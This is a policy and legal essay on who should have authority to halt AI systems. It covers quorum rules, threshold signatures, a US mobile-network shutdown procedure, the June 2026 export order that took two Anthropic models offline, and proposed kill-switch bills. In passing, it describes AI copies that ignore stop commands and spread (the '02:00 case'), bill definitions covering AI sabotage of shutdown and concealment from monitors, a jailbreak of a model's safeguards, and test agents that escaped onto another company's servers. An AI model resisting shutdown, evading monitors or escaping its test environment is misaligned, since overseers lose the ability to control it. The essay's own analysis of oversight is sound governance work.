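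In the example above, the curse is the 41% chance of an unneeded halt under the 1-of-5 rule. With ten equally careful holders the chance would be 65%, and with twenty it would be 88%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage acting alone in such cases. A holder who wanted to halt AI could first talk to the others, or at least ask why none of them had already ordered a halt.

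*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay criticising the argument, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who act without permission sometimes turn out to be right. This matters for halts because the first person to notice a dangerous model might look like a lone alarmist to everyone else.

The curse applies to running a dangerous model as well as to halting one. If several developers can each decide to run such a model, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. A rule that makes halting difficult does not protect against this.

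### One vote to stop, several to restart

A common-sense compromise would let any one holder stop an AI system but require several to restart it.

The main advantage of a halt that doesn't require several officials to agree first is that the system would be off while people discussed whether it was dangerous. This matters because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a missed one. Nobody would have to track down three officials during the night, and an attacker couldn't prevent the halt by cutting the phone lines between them.

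This rule is less extreme than it sounds. Suppose one of five holders stops a model and three must approve a restart. If nobody changes their mind, the model restarts unless at least three holders believe the danger is real. The final result is the same as if stopping the model required three approvals, except that the model is off during the discussion. In general, requiring *r* approvals out of *n* to restart has the same final result as requiring *n* − *r* + 1 to stop. If all five must approve a restart, one stubborn holder can keep the model off indefinitely, and the 41% figure applies to lasting halts as well as short ones.

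A holder who can't be reached counts in effect as a vote to keep the system running when stopping it requires three approvals, and as a vote to keep it off when restarting it requires three. But if a halt lapses after a day without confirmation, the system can restart while the holders are still unreachable, which would be dangerous if the emergency was the reason nobody could reach them.

The first argument against letting one holder order a halt is that about four in ten unneeded alarms would still take the system offline, at least for a while. Frequent false halts could also make engineers slower to respond to a real one, or encourage them to build the kind of unofficial workaround that Feaver worries about in nuclear command.

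A single holder might also act in bad faith. A holder with ties to a competitor would have an obvious motive to misuse the power, and a holder could win concessions from a company just by threatening to halt its main product. An attacker would need to bribe, threaten or impersonate only one person to take a model offline. A holder could also halt the system again a minute after the others restart it, unless the rules require new evidence for a second halt.

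The compromise therefore looks reasonable for suspending one model that no essential service depends on. A society-wide halt could do too much damage in its first hours for one person to order it alone, and the power to do so would be too useful to someone who meant to misuse it. It would be safer to require two or three approvals, with plenty of deputies, and to set the restart rules in law beforehand.

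### Multi-party approval of large computing jobs

A more technical way to share authority is to control the computers themselves. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) describe a way to share control of the "start switch" for risky training runs, or to give it to a third party. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold digital votes and vetoes over the use of large amounts of computing power. The proposal also covers inference, so it could reach models that are already trained. Sastry and colleagues call it speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

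Permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, have been cited as a precedent. The analogy is good for the technology, since in both cases a machine won't work without the right codes. It is weaker for shared authority, because the American locks don't give anyone but the president a say in whether to use the weapons.

The paper raises two other problems. Anyone with a veto over new technology would gain enormous power, which is also the worry when a single holder can stop a model. The voters would also need to know what they were voting on, but the details of a training run may be private or commercially valuable. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might help. A developer might be able to use them to prove certain facts about a planned run without showing its data.

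Unlike a stop button, a start switch keeps a new run from beginning if the voters can't be reached, which does little harm in most cases. It could halt running systems only if their approval had to be renewed regularly. Any failure to vote would then shut them down, including the ones hospitals were using.

### Proving that enough people have agreed

Cryptography can enforce a quorum without a trusted clerk to count the votes. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method that splits a secret number into shares so that any *k* of them reveal it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it.

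For *k* = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Three holders get one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line and find the 7, but a holder with a single point can draw a line through it to any height on the axis. A quorum of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and larger quorums use curves that take more. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a holder learns nothing about the secret from a single point.

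Threshold signatures use a similar idea to sign messages. Each holder uses their share of the key to produce part of a signature, and enough parts combine into one valid signature. No one has to assemble the whole key in one place, where someone could steal it. The night manager in country C could then check a halt order against a single public key without knowing any of the officials who approved it.

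The signature would show that enough shares had been used, but not that the holders had thought independently, that nobody had threatened them, or that they were right about the danger. It also wouldn't make the cloud company obey. Holders could lose their shares, which is another reason to make a valid signature a technical requirement only for the restart.

### How the United States cuts mobile networks

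The United States already has a procedure that involves several parties in an emergency shutdown of a privately owned network. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York road tunnels because they feared similar attacks, without warning the phone companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a review by the presidential advisory committee NSTAC, describes the resulting disorder when people most needed to communicate.

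NSTAC recommended a simple process through which the government would "speak with one voice" and send phone companies orders that they could trust. In March 2006 the National Communications System, a federal body, approved Standard Operating Procedure 303. It covers anything from one tunnel or bridge to a whole metropolitan area, and as NSTAC describes it, it works as follows:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee or the operations centre of the federal Department of Homeland Security decides to request a shutdown.
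2. The National Coordinating Center, a federal office for emergency communications, authenticates the request and asks the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The center notifies the phone companies in the affected area.
4. When it has determined that the shutdown is no longer needed, the center starts a similar process to restore service.

It is unclear whether this is shared authority. NSTAC assigns the decision to the state and federal officials and calls the center an authenticating body, which suggests that it only checks who is calling. But the center also asks whether a shutdown is necessary, which would have little point if it had to pass on every request. The Department of Homeland Security's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) describes a protocol for verifying that circumstances justify a shutdown before it begins, which sounds more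 like a second decision. The phone companies may also have a say. A federal appeals court, in the opinion reprinted in EPIC's *Cert Petition Appendix*, called the procedure a "unified voluntary process", so the message they receive may not be a binding order.

The government has kept secret the details that might settle the matter. In 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for the full text and the list of questions. The department first said it couldn't find the document, but later found it and gave EPIC a copy with large parts redacted. It argued that "bad actors" who knew the procedure could interfere with it or insert themselves into it. EPIC won in the district court in 2013 but lost on appeal in 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016.

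That is a real concern for AI halts too, but officials can keep codes and phone numbers secret while publishing who has to agree and what they have to establish. Without that information, people outside the government can't tell whether the second party can refuse an order or only passes it on.

At least two offices take part in cutting mobile service, but in NSTAC's description the coordinating center determines on its own that the shutdown can end. This is nearly the opposite of the compromise in which one holder can stop an AI system and several must restart it. Easy restoration makes sense for phones, because people need them to call for help and a working network is normally the safe state. Running is not the safe state for an AI system that is ignoring commands, so a halt procedure copied directly from this one would make the restart too easy.

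In August 2011 the San Francisco transit agency BART cut mobile service in four stations for three hours to prevent a protest over a police killing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, writes that BART "supposedly" used the federal procedure, and EPIC's account leaves unclear whether it did. If BART acted alone, nobody had to ask the federal questions, because a procedure like this only restrains officials who need someone else to cut the service. A three-signature rule for AI halts would have the same limit, since it would not by itself prevent a cloud company from switching off its own servers.

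## Presidents and ministers acting under general laws

In June 2026, the US government used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Congress had passed no law on AI shutdowns, and no second official had to agree to the order.

A legislature may give an executive the authority to halt AI through a statute written for that purpose, which sets out who can give the order, on what grounds and to whom. Otherwise, a president or minister has to rely on a broadly worded general law written for trade, war or disasters. A general law is available immediately, but no legislature has ever decided that the executive should have the power to halt AI, so the first dispute is likely to be about whether the law applies.

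American courts still use a 1952 case to decide such disputes. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories five years earlier.

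### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic received an order in a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos to selected partners and Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, to the public. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

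Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses such letters to tell one company privately that it needs a licence from now on. BIS usually restricts a technology by publishing a rule for every exporter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Nobody had used one before to cut off every foreigner everywhere. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter and its threat of prosecution.

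Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in "military-intelligence" use. That section covers a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, finds the section an odd basis for a ban on all foreigners and points out that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses he meant.

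Four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets for identifying an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. His answer leaves open whether and how Commerce met the public-notice requirement.

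Americans lost access to both models, although Lutnick's letter did not forbid them to use either, because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. R Street Institute, a think tank, explains that customers sign up with an email address, that nobody asks their nationality, and that cheap software can disguise their location. Knowing where every user was would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. The restriction on Fable lasted until Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June.

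The worldwide halt was therefore a side effect of a rule about who could use the models. A company that checked its customers' passports could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans. Such an order would achieve even less in the 02:00 case, where thousands of copies are ignoring their developer. The copies can keep running without foreign customers. The order would make it illegal for the developer to send more copies abroad, but the developer is not the one sending them.

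### What the two sides said about the danger

Both sides accept that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about what it made possible. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that gave users something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

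Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a much more limited technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

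Spencer Fane's account falls in between. The testers had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaws, which sounds more serious than fixing them, but less capable models could reproduce the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on whether Fable was unusually dangerous, though much of it comes from Anthropic's own tests. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation, which it has not published.

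### Is using a model remotely an export?

Officials wrote the export rules for things that cross a border or change hands. A person using Fable gets answers from Anthropic's servers, but the model itself doesn't move. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered three things that Commerce might be treating as the export.

The model's weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them. So a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw.

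The model's answers might also count as exports. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which include software for cyberattacks, so an answer containing a working attack could be an export. Because most answers contain no such information, Commerce could justify blocking all of them only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed on that point.

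The order therefore depended on the broadest reading, that access to the running model counts as an export. Rozenshtein thought this far from clear, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls toward covering such use. Rozenshtein still called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its legal basis.

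The Harvard Law Review essay examines the published text and is more sceptical. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone chatting with Fable does not see its weights, architecture or source code. The essay concludes that calling such a chat a release is "a considerable stretch", although it accepts that employees who handle the weights are probably covered.

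Commerce could reply that users can learn a lot about a model just by questioning it. In a practice called distillation, a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model one.

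The argument about dangerous answers doesn't justify the order either. Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any category of output, and the answers he might have worried about did not exist yet.

BIS's past advice is also awkward for Commerce. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. On the government's side, Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always reached intangible technology and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to think a model can be a controlled item, but it doesn't show that answering a foreigner's question exports the model.

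For ordinary customers, then, the case against the order looks stronger, but it might still have lost in court. A pending bill on remote access may mean that BIS lacks the power, or only that some members of Congress wanted to remove doubt. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves, which would weaken Commerce's position, but judges often defer to the executive on national security. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging agencies, so a company has to show that an order exceeded the government's powers, not merely that it was badly reasoned.

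One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The American company had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that Commerce had rescinded the order a week after the filing and that Legion had dropped its claims. No court ruled on whether using a model is an export.

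BIS has since moved to regulate one kind of remote use openly. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that restricts remote access to advanced AI chips and servers in overseas data centres. The rule covers hardware, so it does not settle the question about models.

### Other laws a president might use

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 appears more powerful. Once a president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, they can block transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services.

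However, the act has an exception for "informational materials", which the president may not restrict. In 2020 federal judges relied on this exception to block President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Congress passed a law aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it. A model's answers are arguably informational materials too, as Legion claimed in its lawsuit. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. That decision left the power to block transactions in place, but it was a warning against reading large new powers into the act's general wording. If an American company's model went wrong in an American data centre, the president would also struggle to describe the threat as foreign.

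The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies inside the United States to put certain contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which Congress has defined broadly. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a legal memorandum, considers how a government might use these powers to control AI. Officials could give scarce chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to put different work ahead of dangerous models. They might also claim first use of cloud computers in a crisis. It would be a small extension to claim the machines that a dangerous model needs and leave them idle, though a court might well question how this promoted production.

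The memorandum calls such uses of the act unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the act to get more masks and ventilators made. Critics have argued that a law about production cannot support restrictions, but the memorandum finds this objection legally dubious. A more basic difficulty is that Congress renewed the act in 2019 only until September 2025, so any later order would depend on a further extension.

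Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a shutdown power. During a war or the threat of one, the president may close any facility for wire communication. The president may close radio stations in a broader set of emergencies, including a "state of public peril". A president might argue that a data centre's cables and network equipment are a wire facility, and close them to disconnect the data centre. In the 02:00 case, this would stop the copies from spreading, though they would keep running inside the building. But an AI accident is not a threat of war, and the building's other customers would lose their connections too. The memorandum lists this law among its less promising options.

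| Law | When a president can use it | Whom it reaches | Could it halt AI inside the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Risk to national security from an export | Companies dealing with foreign persons | Only if the company can't separate foreign users from Americans |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Not where everything is domestic; informational materials exempt |
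| Defense Production Act | Need related to national defence, if Congress has kept the act in force | US companies | Indirectly, by redirecting chips, computers or staff |
| Section 706 | War or threat of war, for wired networks | Owners of communications facilities | It could disconnect a data centre, but not clearly stop the computers |

A president could try to use any of these laws, but none clearly authorises an order to stop running AI in the United States. BIS could come closest to a society-wide halt by sending "is informed" letters to every frontier developer on the same evening. The letters' effect would depend on how many developers had learned to check nationality since June.

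British ministers have a better tool in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a general emergency law. It lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and existing law would be too slow or ineffective. The regulations can prohibit specified activities, so they could probably cover running a dangerous model. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The need for Parliament's approval would restrain a minister more than a commerce secretary is restrained when issuing an "is informed" letter.

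### Speed, intelligence and elections

Defenders of executive authority say that a president can act quickly, sees secret intelligence and answers to voters. The June order is some evidence for the claim about speed, since Anthropic had both models off within hours, whereas Congress would have needed weeks to pass a law and BIS months to write an ordinary rule. But a statute could let an official act just as fast. The June order was quick because it needed no rule-making process and no signatures from other departments, and a legislature can waive both for the first day or two and require them later. The need for speed supports a power to suspend a model briefly, but it does little to justify keeping the model off for weeks without a published reason.

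Improvising powers from general laws can also delay a shutdown. An official in the 02:00 case would first have to work out which law applied, and the night manager at the cloud company might call a lawyer before obeying an order with a doubtful legal basis.

Access to intelligence matters most when the danger comes from people. A government may know that a foreign spy agency is trying to exploit a model when the developer has no idea. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier laboratories should be a national responsibility, not a private business decision. If the model is misbehaving, the government has to ask the developer for the logs. In either case, intelligence agencies can brief an official with statutory powers as easily as they can brief the president, so the government's access to intelligence supports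 giving it a role but doesn't show that the president should make the decision.

The premise about elections is weaker than it sounds, because Lutnick holds no elected office and the president he serves cannot run again. Voters also need to know what the government did and why, but they learned of the order from Anthropic, and the letter became public through the press. They could react in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The result may well lead to investigations and new laws, but it does not show whether voters thought the June order was a mistake. A company that had lost its main product would also have waited nearly five months for the election.

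### The rule-of-law objections

Days before the order, Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the administration for governing AI through broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rule-making. On 2 June, ten days before Anthropic needed a licence, the administration had published an executive order that set up voluntary government testing and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models.

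Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that the June order violated three principles: people should be able to know the rules that bind them and adjust their conduct beforehand, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and the government should treat like cases alike.

Frazier acknowledges a partial answer to the objection about secrecy, which is that governments sometimes have to withhold information. Publishing the details of a jailbreak, for example, would help attackers. But officials can publish the standard they apply without publishing the evidence in a particular case. It is also unfair to expect a legislature to write a rule for a danger that nobody foresaw, but it can decide in advance who will judge such a danger, what reasons they must give and how a company can appeal.

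Unequal treatment is harder to excuse. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government should have applied the same restriction to both models or to neither. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. Lutnick may have had evidence that Fable was different, but he published no explanation. And although a regulator has to start with some company, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

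The administration's history with Anthropic made it natural to suspect favouritism. In February 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for these actions "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that the judge found the designation was unlawful retaliation.

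A divided appeals panel in Washington was more deferential in September, ruling that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case concerned the export order, and retaliation in February does not prove retaliation in June. Still, a developer that has quarrelled with the government can't count on a court to protect it from a halt, especially within days.

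Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" when such an assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He has an obvious interest in rules that his company can predict. But his proposal addresses the main weakness of the June order, because courts, rivals and voters could compare the government's claim with an outside assessment. Emergencies would need a faster track, because outside testers could not finish an assessment in time.

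### A president who will not act

Most of these objections concern a president who halts AI too readily. General laws offer even less protection against a president who refuses to halt it, because they permit presidents to act but rarely require them to. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). If he kept that vow in an emergency, nobody could require him to declare one.

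His administration has kept the tools. Kessler said in July that companies now knew BIS had ways to limit the spread of their models. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. That month *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system for models under a framework that the administration had not released. A president can oppose slowing the industry and still be willing to stop one company. General powers might therefore produce false halts for uncooperative developers and missed halts for favoured ones.

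An executive unwilling to order a shutdown could also prevent others from carrying one out. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This sensibly protects against a supplier withdrawing during a war, but if the system began to misbehave, its developer might have to ask a president who had promised not to slow AI down for permission to switch it off.

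## Officials empowered by laws written for AI shutdowns

A law written for AI shutdowns can settle in advance what the Commerce Department had to improvise in June 2026. Of the five schemes in the table, only the European one is in force.

| Scheme | Who decides | Whom they must consult | Addressee | Review | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Homeland Security secretary, through the federal cybersecurity agency | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | The company that operates the system and offers it to others | Petition to the secretary; federal appeals court | Bill in a House committee |
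| FRONTIER Act (US) | Commerce secretary | Under secretary for AI security | The developer, and anyone who knowingly acts with it | Hearing in the department; federal district court once the order is final | Bill in two House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| California panel's report | State officials | For the legislature to decide | Companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system | For the legislature to decide | Recommendations without legal force |
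| Alex Sobel's amendment (UK) | Ministers | — | Data-centre operators | High Court | Not law; the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A board of national representatives, before evaluating a model | The provider of a general-purpose model | EU courts | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

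A bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to take any action proportionate to a "covered incident," from suspending one account to shutting down an AI system. The secretary must first determine that such an incident has occurred. The secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, neither of whom can block the decision.

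The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

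The minimum harm requirement applies only to unintended conduct. A coding assistant that deletes a file it was told to keep has arguably pursued an unintended goal, in which case only the proportionality requirement protects its developer from a shutdown. This supports Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that it remains unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, and a company whose main product is offline could lose a great deal while it waits.

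The secretary can act only after an incident, which makes the bill less useful than its sponsors suggest. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents it as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the jailbreak behind the June order, when Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law". But a jailbreak is something a person does to a model, so it would not have been a covered incident unless the secretary argued that the jailbroken Fable was pursuing a goal Anthropic had not intended. Without that argument, a government worried about the flaw would still have had to use export law.

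In the 02:00 case, copies that resist stop commands would meet the first definition, but faulty relay software might still be the cause. The secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred before anyone knew whether it had. The order would go to the developer, who is already trying to stop the copies. It would reach the two cloud companies only if they also offered the model to customers and earned enough from it.

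### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader oversight bill on the same day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no one has been hurt yet. The term means a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

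The secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. The secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a full written finding, which a federal district court can set aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

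These safeguards have a gap. A provisional order can last up to 45 days, and until the secretary issues a final order, courts may hear only constitutional claims against it. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, there is no final order for a court to review. A secretary could therefore take a company's main product offline for six weeks on weak evidence without defending the decision before a judge. Congress would at least receive a copy of the order within three days, and the secretary could not issue another one on the same facts.

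The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists this limit among the main features of the emergency power. It would rule out another improvised halt like the one in June, but only if the government gave catastrophic risk as its reason. Lutnick's letter cited military-intelligence use, so a later secretary might give the same reason and argue that the limit didn't apply.

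If Congress passed both bills as drafted, they could conflict. The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reading any other law as authorising such a halt unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's own procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer that received an order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. The government might reply that one Congress cannot prevent a later one from creating a new power, but that reply would depend on the Kill Switch Act having passed last. Adding a reference to the FRONTIER Act's procedure to the Kill Switch Act would avoid the dispute.

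Neither bill is close to becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has been with two committees since July. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

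Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but not to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but thinks divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

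### Europe and Britain

Unlike either American secretary, the European Commission can already "request" that a provider restrict a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission may then make the request if it considers this necessary and appropriate. The request works much like a halt order because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it. The provider can challenge the request in the EU courts, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

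This power can keep a product off the European market, but a provider could comply by cutting off its European customers and still run the model for everyone else. In the 02:00 case, a recall might not cover the copies on country B's servers even if country B were in the EU, because those copies would not be serving customers. The sequence of evaluation and dialogue is also better suited to a defect that experts discover over several weeks than to one that appears overnight.

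In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would direct shutdown orders at data-centre operators, with recourse to the High Court. Such an order could stop whatever is running in a data centre, including a stolen model or one whose developer is abroad, whereas an order to a developer works only if the developer can still stop its model. But other customers in the data centre would lose service, and Britain could enforce the orders only on computers in its own territory.

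The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The title of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the objection that a British switch would not protect the country from systems built in the United States. This is a good reason not to rely on a national power alone, but a weaker reason to do without one, because an American order might not reach the operator of a British data centre running dangerous copies. Without a national power, ministers would then have to use the Civil Contingencies Act and persuade a court that it covered the case.

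### Tests that escape and models nobody sells

The Kill Switch Act may not cover the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in began in a test. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation that encouraged them to look for ways to break into computers, and the Act covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

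Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and another company's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", a term the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. Homeland Security's reading fits the bill's purpose better, but lawyers should not have to settle the question while the agents are loose.

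Some exclusion makes sense because developers run these tests to provoke dangerous behaviour, and they might run fewer if every success could lead to a government order. An exclusion for conduct that stays inside the test environment would protect that work without covering escapes from that environment.

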